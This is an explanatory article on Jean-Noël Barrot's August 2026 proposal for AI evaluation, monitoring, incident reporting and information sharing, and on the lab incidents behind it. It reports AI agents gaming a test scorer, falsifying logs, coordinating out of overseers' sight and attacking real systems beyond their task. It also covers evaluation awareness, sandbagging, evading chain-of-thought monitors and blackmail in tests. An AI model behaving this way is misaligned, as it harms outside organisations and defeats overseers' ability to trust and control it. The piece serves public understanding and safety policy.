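# Jean-Noël Barrot's August 2026 call for AI guardrails: evaluation, monitoring, incident reporting and information sharing

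## What Barrot said on 27 August 2026

On 27 August 2026, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot told business leaders in Paris that artificial intelligence must answer for what it does. He proposed a "discipline de l'IA" (a discipline for AI) based on four principles: evaluate models before deployment, monitor them afterwards, report incidents, and share information between states. He was speaking at the annual meeting of MEDEF, France's largest employers' federation, about European sovereignty in AI, meaning Europe's ability to build and use the technology without depending on the goodwill of the United States or China.

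An AI model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT. Debates about AI safety mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company that developed it. Before deployment, the company's own staff may use the model, sometimes for months, which is called internal use.

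Neither the foreign ministry's website nor vie-publique.fr, where the French state collects public speeches, appears to carry an official text of what Barrot said. A communiqué from that day, the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Ukraine* (2026), is about his phone call with his Ukrainian counterpart. Any account of the speech therefore relies on press reports. Most of the detail comes from the Egyptian site El Balad, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National and the French technology site KultureGeek, which credits the news agency AFP. Of these, only KultureGeek and El Balad list the four principles, and their accounts are so similar that both may be based on a single agency dispatch, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than two independent reports would be.

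### A speech about sovereignty

Barrot's full title is Minister for Europe and Foreign Affairs. He is also vice-president of MoDem, a centrist party allied with President Emmanuel Macron since 2017, according to Boursorama's *"Pour être crédible", le prochain président devra "rendre le pouvoir aux Français"*. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, he was one of two ministers who represented France at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023.

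MEDEF (Mouvement des entreprises de France) held its late-summer gathering, the Rencontre des Entrepreneurs de France (La REF), on 26 and 27 August at Roland-Garros, the tennis stadium that hosts the French Open. CCI France International's *LA REF 2026* describes it as the big economic event after the summer holidays, with company heads, public officials and experts among the guests. *Saint Martin to be present at La REF 2026* (Bouard, 2026) put expected attendance at more than 13,000.

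With a presidential election due in 2027, the meeting also opened the campaign. Euractiv's *L'annuler, la brûler ?* reported that the main candidates debated one another there for the first time on the day Barrot spoke, before some 6,000 business leaders. They paid little attention to technology. Alliancy's *Le numérique cherche encore sa place dans le débat présidentiel* (2026) noted that MEDEF's president, Patrick Martin, barely touched on digital matters in a speech of nearly 45 minutes, and that nobody asked the candidates directly about them. The candidates of the right talked about simplification and deregulation, so an appeal for new checks on a technology went somewhat against the mood of the meeting.

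Barrot's call for guardrails also had no counterpart in the other big European speech of the day, which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave at the same event. The Commission did publish her text. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*, von der Leyen (2026) listed AI as the fifth of six challenges and summed up the European strategy as "produce and deploy". She spoke of computing power, chips, and the use of AI in factories and hospitals. She did not mention testing models or reporting incidents in her passage on AI, and elsewhere she promised to cut the administrative burden on all companies by 25% by 2029.

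Much of Barrot's own speech made a similar case. He said Europe had fallen behind in AI, but that the lag was "réversible". According to ABC Color, he said American investment in AI could reach a trillion dollars in 2026, while Chinese developers were giving away leading models to win influence and market share around the world. The newspaper calls these models open source, but the more exact term is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Barrot contrasted the American and Chinese efforts with Europe's, which was mobilising as much as €200 billion for 19 "AI factories" and five larger "gigafactories", computing centres for training advanced models. He recalled that Europe had built Airbus to compete with Boeing when people thought it incapable of doing so.

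The danger Barrot stressed most to this audience was dependence. Relying entirely on others "exposes us to the risk of a 'kill switch'", he said, as quoted by The National. His concern was that whoever controls the strongest models, or the infrastructure and components behind them, could cut off access to coerce or punish. In June, the US administration had suspended foreign users' access to two models from Anthropic, an American developer. Yet a survey of about a thousand executives, presented at La REF on the day of the speech, suggests that French businesses reacted calmly to the suspension. FW.MEDIA's *IA : l’Europe n’a plus un problème de diagnostic* reports that 73% said it had not changed their position, and that sovereignty made up only 11% of the criteria they cited for choosing an AI product.

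Barrot also said that in less than three years Europe had moved from a logic of regulation to one of capacity and power. According to El Balad, he acknowledged past criticism of the regulatory approach. He called for a discipline of AI in the same speech in which he counted it as progress that Europe no longer thought about AI mainly in terms of rules. This matters for interpreting the limits he put on his proposal.

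### The four principles and their wording

According to KultureGeek, Barrot said that AI must also be held to account ("L'intelligence artificielle doit elle aussi avoir à rendre des comptes"). In practice, the duties would fall on the companies that build and release models and, for the last principle, on governments, though his wording puts them on the technology itself.

Barrot called these principles simple, and he doesn't define their terms in any of the press accounts. He listed them in the order they would apply to a model. Evaluation comes before deployment, and in the field it usually means testing what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. Monitoring starts once outside users have access, to find harm that the tests missed. An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, and Barrot wanted somebody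 to report such events (the French verb is "notifier"). Sharing information between states comes last, presumably because governments need results from the other three before they have much to share.

KultureGeek and El Balad both report that Barrot wanted to avoid the gravest dangers of AI without curbing innovation, slowing progress or delaying the spread of AI through economies and societies. The focus on the gravest dangers narrows the proposal considerably, since it need not cover, for example, a chatbot that gives bad tax advice or a dispute over copyright. Barrot's aim also implies that guardrails can work without slowing AI down, although any test that must finish before a release could in principle delay that release.

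The French account quotes Barrot calling his proposal "discipline". He used "garde-fous", usually translated as "guardrails", in a different sentence about an AI "livrée à elle-même et sans garde-fous" (left to itself and without guardrails). El Balad's Arabic report loses this distinction by using *dawabit* (controls) for both words. "A call for AI guardrails" is a fair summary of the speech, though not quite his phrase.

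Barrot's four verbs, evaluate, monitor, notify and share, fit a discipline, which people have to keep practising, better than a guardrail, which is a fixed barrier. They all describe ways of finding things out and passing them on. The quoted words don't mention authorising or forbidding a model, so the proposal, as reported, stops short of certification, in which a body with the authority to refuse formally decides whether a product may go on the market. Barrot may have gone further in a passage that no reporter picked up, but nothing in the accounts suggests it.

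### Three risks and a "third way"

Barrot said it would be a mistake to underestimate the risks of AI. ABC Color lists three that he named: AI escaping its creators, harm to the integrity of persons or to democracy, and the financial and economic risk that a bubble in AI investment might burst.

On loss of control, KultureGeek quotes Barrot describing a scenario in which "la créature échapperait à son créateur" ("the creature would escape its creator"). It reports that he gave recent incidents involving Anthropic and OpenAI models as examples. Those incidents occurred in July 2026 and are the immediate background to the four principles.

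Of the three risks, the principles suit loss of control best, because testers can look for signs of it before a release, and a developer or a government can watch for it afterwards. The fit is more mixed for harm to persons or to democracy, because some of that harm comes from what a model can do, which tests can measure in advance, and some from what people decide to do with it, which may only show up later in monitoring. The four principles do not address a financial bubble. Investors can lose their money on a model that passes every safety test, and a bank regulator would learn very little from an incident report about a malfunctioning program. Barrot also called for Europe to spend heavily on catching up, which sits a little awkwardly with this third warning, and the press accounts do not show how he reconciled the two.

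Barrot presented the proposal as part of a European "troisième voie", or third way, between "l'intelligence artificielle du toujours plus" (the AI of ever more), which has no guardrails, and "l'IA de la censure" (the AI of censorship). The third way would be an AI that is politically agnostic and respects people, the planet and the diversity of cultures. ABC Color adds that it would serve the common good and that Europe means to embody it. In the reported sentence, Barrot did not link either of the other two kinds of AI to a country. Listeners could easily have taken the first to mean the United States and the second China, particularly as he warned elsewhere in the speech against a few "monopoles étrangers, chinois ou américains" (foreign monopolies, Chinese or American) taking all the profits of AI.

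The third way and the four principles are separable. A government could test models for dangerous capabilities without caring whether they were politically agnostic, and a model that respected every culture could still be unsafe. Barrot seems to have joined them because both counter the claim that Europe must choose between no rules and stifling ones.

### What he left unspecified

As reported, the principles fit into a single sentence, and a good deal that would decide their effect is missing from it.

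Barrot spoke of "models" without saying which ones. A rule for frontier models alone would bind a small number of companies, while a rule for every model would apply to thousands of small developers, some of them perhaps in his audience. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot easily monitor how they use it, let alone recall it. "Evaluate before deploying" also sets the deadline for evaluation at release, so on a plain reading it would not apply to a company that runs a powerful model only internally.

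The accounts also don't specify who would do the evaluating. It could be the developer, an outside firm the developer hires, or an AI safety institute (called a security institute in some countries), a government body that tests advanced models. Britain has AISI, the United States has CAISI and France has INESIA. These three kinds of evaluator differ in how much access they have to a model and how much they stand to lose from an unwelcome finding, so the choice affects how far anyone should trust the result.

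It is unclear what a developer would have to do after a bad evaluation result. If an evaluation found that a model would help an untrained person attack a power grid, the developer might have to fix the fault, delay the release or only publish the finding, or it might have no obligation at all. Barrot insisted that he did not want to delay the spread of AI, which makes it harder to guess which of these he had in mind. It is also unclear how incident reporting would work, because neither report of the four principles gives a threshold of seriousness, a deadline or the name of the authority that would receive the notice.

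It is also unclear which level of government Barrot had in mind. The European Union already has the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that puts special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Euronews' *Les nouvelles règles de l'UE sur l'IA entrent en vigueur* (2026) reported that its rules on AI models had become enforceable on 2 August, less than four weeks before Barrot spoke. Some of the Act's obligations apply wherever a provider is based if its AI system concerns users in the Union, as a lawyer explains in JSS's *AI Act* (2026). Yet neither KultureGeek nor El Balad reports that Barrot mentioned the Act when he set out his principles. He may have been describing the EU's newly enforceable rules as a model for other countries, asking for something stricter, or proposing an agreement among governments outside EU law. A foreign minister's call to share information "entre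 États" ("between states") suggests an international arrangement, though the phrase would fit the Union's 27 members just as well.

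## The laboratory incidents behind the call

KultureGeek links Barrot's remark about the creature and its creator to a July 2026 attack by nearly 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. An agent is a model that works on tasks by taking actions, such as running programs, instead of only answering questions. With no human directing them, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Barrot also cited Anthropic, whose Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In both cases, the developers were testing their own models' hacking ability.

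Developers run such tests to learn how much damage a model could do if someone misused it. They place the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and give it problems such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. They also switch off some of the safeguards in the commercial product, including the filters that block dangerous requests, because the filters would make the model score below its real ability. During the test, the sandbox is therefore the main safeguard keeping the model away from other people's computers.

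### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first signs appeared during training in May, two months before the attack. OpenAI agents that could not reach files they needed began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and some got onto the internet in ways the company had not intended. An internal team noticed this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who later dealt with the problem did not understand that the agents had built a message board, or why that mattered.

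On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the internal service to pass messages. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until their traffic brought the service down on 4 July. The next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. Staff took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

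By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the live systems that run Hugging Face's service. They ran code on dozens of servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous system of AI agents that had taken many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, and thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. Neither guess was right. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with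 leading commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the work because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July another monitoring alert about OpenAI's internal systems led staff to the agents, which by then had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. Responders found the link on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably involved. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on 21 July, ten days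 after the intrusion started and more than three weeks after the alert that did not stop the tests.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It gave a fuller account at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August, and released its technical report on 26 August, the day before Barrot brought up the story at Roland-Garros. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts that report at 37 pages. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page review on the same day as the report.

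OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and attributed it partly to safeguards it had not extended to these tests. It already monitored models' written reasoning as they worked during much of its training and most internal coding, but not during the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

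Both estimates come from OpenAI's own experiments after the event, and the first assumes the monitoring system it had in August, not the one it had in early July. The alert of 27 June is another reason for caution, because staff received it two weeks before the intrusion, understood roughly what the agents were doing, and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told its responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

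### The outside review

METR tests AI models and studies their risks, and Redwood Research works on AI safety. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and records. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the review with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells.

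The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended because of a fault in the test that its makers had missed. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the answers improperly. The reviewers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents had nothing to gain from the attack.

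Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, while others refused to join. Some also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and the reviewers found altered entries, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Greenblatt notes that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people and were instead trying to deceive the scorer.

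Barrot's image of a creature escaping its creator therefore fits in one respect, since the agents left the environment that was supposed to hold them and attacked a company that no person had told them to attack. It fits less well if it suggests a machine that wanted its freedom, because the agents broke into Hugging Face to improve a test score. That goal may make them harder to take seriously than Barrot's creature, but it did not lessen the damage to the company.

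OpenAI set the terms of the review, which limit what it can establish. Almost all the records the researchers read date from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the early signs in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation, so the review does not independently judge why staff let the tests continue on 27 June. The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, which is one reason to treat the headline numbers as approximate.

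OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It also discloses that its researchers worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their findings. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and why, but weak evidence of how the company handled them.

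### Anthropic's test runs

OpenAI's notice of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

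The earliest of these runs took place in April, about three months before anyone noticed them. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems within days, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing.

Irregular, an outside firm that builds tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environment. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access and was instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, so Claude did not have to defeat any barrier to get out.

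The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It identified the company as real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It considered that it might be on the real internet, but again concluded that it was in a simulation. The third, an internal research model, broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

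On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. An alignment failure, or misalignment, means that the model itself tends to act in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that the models had done the tasks they were given in the test while holding a false belief about where they were. This was still its published view when Barrot spoke, and it fits poorly with his image, in which the creature is at fault.

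Four days after the speech, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which kept the operational explanation but added two alignment problems. In a later full assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now found that the models had favoured interpretations of the evidence that let them continue, and had been reckless about causing harm.

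Some of the evidence for this came from reruns in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer to the model that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the proof was unambiguous. The internal research model had looked like the encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself, but it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

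The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic had missed the incident in its July search and came across it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

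Anthropic maintains that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been sealed as intended. Claude reached real systems because the setup was faulty, and it kept attacking them because of its biased reasoning and recklessness.

### Harm during safety testing

In all these cases, the harm occurred while the developers were testing their models for safety, with their commercial products' safeguards turned off or reduced. No customer was using the models at the time. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

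These incidents fit poorly with the first two principles Barrot listed. "Evaluate before deploying" requires the very activity that went wrong here, and monitoring after deployment would begin too late to catch it. A prototype that never goes on sale might not come under either duty, or under laws written around product releases. Incident reporting and information sharing fit better, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it for four days after its disclosure, and the organisations that Claude broke into went much longer without knowing that anything had happened.

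The incidents are a poor reason to test less, because a developer needs to measure what its model can do in order to choose safeguards. Leaving the safeguards on during tests would be safer but would hide some of the model's capabilities. Anthropic has instead tightened its testing conditions. It now asks outside testers to keep models off the internet by default, state exactly which systems a model may attack, check that each task is solvable, and watch the runs live so that they can stop them.

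Moving the tests to a public body would not remove the danger. On 4 August Britain's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. By mid-October, agents from leading laboratories had left their test environments and attacked outside organisations in more than 100 known cases, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relayed a Fortune article. The targets included websites of US government agencies.

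## What an evaluation before deployment can show

Evaluation before deployment, Barrot's first principle, covers a model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Testers use different methods for each.

A capability test measures the most a model can achieve at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network. Testers often run it with the filters off, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the tests that went wrong. A propensity test gives the model a chance to misbehave and records how often it does. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a simulated research task in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. In a safeguard test, the filters stay on and testers try to get past them, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it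 should refuse.

Two products with the same capabilities can carry different risks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's testing). A test of hacking skill with the filters off would give the same result for both. But Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so a user with bad intentions could get more help from it.

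### How one evaluation worked

Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its deployment in 2026 and published enough detail for readers to follow the evaluation from start to finish.

The testers began with a threat, in this case a model that carries out a whole cyberattack on a company by itself. Such an attack takes sustained planning, which a quiz about hacking would not measure, so experts built a "cyber range", a simulated network that an attacker has to work through machine by machine. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a small corporate network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need around 20 hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Because the attack has so many steps, testers can also measure how far a model gets when it fails.

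The next task was elicitation, bringing out everything the model can do. Models do better with good tools, clear instructions and plenty of room to work, so a tester who doesn't provide these will underestimate them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at the range, each with up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

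Testers also need a threshold, a level of performance that counts as success. On the range, a model had to complete all 32 steps. For a larger set of shorter tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. Neither threshold marks the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, which somebody other than the testers has to decide.

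AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it. It got through 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes are enough to show that the model can carry out this attack, but ten attempts are too few to establish how often it would succeed. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). The attack starts after the intruder has got into the network, and AISI notes that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. The result therefore applies to small, undefended networks that someone has already entered, and does not show that the model could rob a bank that has a security team. However, the model's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with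 a larger budget might have got further than AISI did.

### Why test before release

Evaluating a model before release makes sense only if its dangerous properties already exist by then, tests can find them, and the results can change what the developer or a government does next.

The AISI result supports the first premise, because Mythos Preview could already attack a network when the institute tested it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides broader evidence from a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that those agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

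Barrot's wording leaves a gap for internal use, and this finding makes that gap more serious. METR prefers to assess a whole company periodically rather than test each model when it goes on sale.

Some dangers arise after the test. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. On the first range alone, the rise from 3 successes to 6 could easily be chance, but the second range makes a real improvement more likely. The model's name had not changed, so anyone relying on the earlier result would have underestimated the newer version. Outside programmers can also build better tools around a model once they have access to it. An evaluation before deployment therefore shows the dangers of a particular version with particular tools, which is narrower than "evaluate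 models" suggests.

### Models that recognise tests

The premise that tests can find dangerous properties is the hardest to defend. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

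OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The second finding makes the first more serious, because testers look in the chain of thought for signs that a model has recognised a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's February assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 mainly over evaluation awareness.

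Exame's account of the blackmail tests shows how hard it is to interpret a good score. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives, so the figure does not show how often it would do so in everyday use. Anthropic later changed its training and reported in May 2026 that several newer models had not attempted blackmail in the same test, but cautioned that the models' prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the result. The models may have become less willing to blackmail people, or they may have learned to recognise that particular story. Rerunning the original test cannot show which, so researchers need unfamiliar situations. A follow-up study in the summer of 2026 used new simulations to look for sabotaged code and help with covering up fraud.

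A model doesn't always behave better when it believes it is being tested. In the incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told it was in a simulation and broke into real systems. A model may take more risks when it thinks nothing is at stake, so a test could overstate how badly it behaves in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort a result in either direction, and testers often can't tell which.

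Developers can look for sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance or refusals, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic reasoned that a model that regularly held back would probably mention it in its written reasoning at least sometimes. Mowshowitz doubts this will remain true of more capable models. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra somewhat supports that doubt, though it concerns a different company's model.

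### Time, access and equipment

A test can also miss a danger because it is too short. Before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had worried most about agents working for long periods on networked systems, and such work is hard to reproduce in a day.

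Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, and announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies still decide how much outsiders may see, and judges this to be far from the independence expected of bank examiners. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a report, published in November, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers cannot check the report's conclusions against all the evidence METR's researchers saw.

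Results also depend heavily on how testers prompt and equip a model. In its set of shorter tasks, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the maximum on the cyber range, and provides only a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. AISI does this to compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the limits understate what the models can do. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task would have to be before they started to fail.

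Even with the limit, the test is becoming too easy for the strongest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A test is called saturated when models score close to 100% on it, because it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research are saturated, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

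Small choices in a test's design can also affect its results. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned that scores can change when testers offer multiple-choice answers instead of asking open questions, or reorder the answers. A model that handles a dangerous request well in the first message of a conversation may give in by the fifth. Some tests measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis who needed to be directed to help.

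Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. AISI looked for it in five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the tester doesn't notice, the model gets credit for a skill it may not have. A tester who notices but discards the affected runs loses evidence of the model's tendency to cheat.

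### What a thousand clean runs prove

Even if a developer avoids all these problems and sees no failures in 1,000 tests of a model, some failures are still likely once the model has enough users. The developer can use simple arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on how many.

If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance that a single run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 1,000 independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*) to the power of 1,000. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which here is about 0.3%. A tester who sees 1,000 clean runs can therefore rule out a higher failure rate at 95% confidence, meaning that a higher rate would produce 1,000 clean runs less than 5% of the time.

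When a system completes a large number of test runs without failing, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, which is three divided by the number of runs. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%, a rate that would produce 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Failures per million uses at that rate |
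|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

In the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, researchers ran each model 20 times and warned that this was too few to rank models by safety. A model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still misbehave as often as about one time in seven, as the top row of the table shows. The bottom row gives the number of runs without misbehavior a developer would need to lower that limit to one in a million. That many runs may be feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but hardly for a 20-hour cyberattack.

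The calculation also makes generous assumptions. It treats the runs as independent, but 1,000 runs may consist of 20 scenarios with 50 small variations each. If the variations hardly affect the model's behaviour, the evidence is little stronger than 20 runs would provide. The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 0.6%. Finally, it assumes that the test resembles real use, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass three million runs, so adding more runs does not solve this problem.

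An average failure rate can be the wrong measure of a safeguard. Ordinary users' requests are more or less random, but attackers search for a request that works and then repeat or share it. If one jailbreak attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the safeguard fails 0.01% of the time against random attempts and close to 100% of the time against anyone who has found that jailbreak. Safeguard testing therefore relies on skilled people who try to break in, as well as on large numbers of automated prompts.

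### Whether the result changes the decision

Test results appear to have delayed or altered some models. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protection against misuse in cyberattacks. In the meantime it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this account in a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He was defending the company's record and had reason to present the delay as a sacrifice, though the dates are specific enough to check.

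X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August after internal evaluations showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. The model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, although it also rated that model critical, with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI's pre-release tests had shown that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and the company adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse.

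A result is less likely to change a decision if nobody has said in advance which result would. Anthropic gave teams of specialists access to Mythos 5.2 to see how much it helped with difficult scientific projects, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company had not made clear what kind of higher number would have crossed it.

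The same difficulty came up with automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. When a developer defines the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, it can easily decide a borderline case in its own favour without anyone acting in bad faith. The law determines whether a public authority can overrule that judgement.

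### METR's review of October 2026

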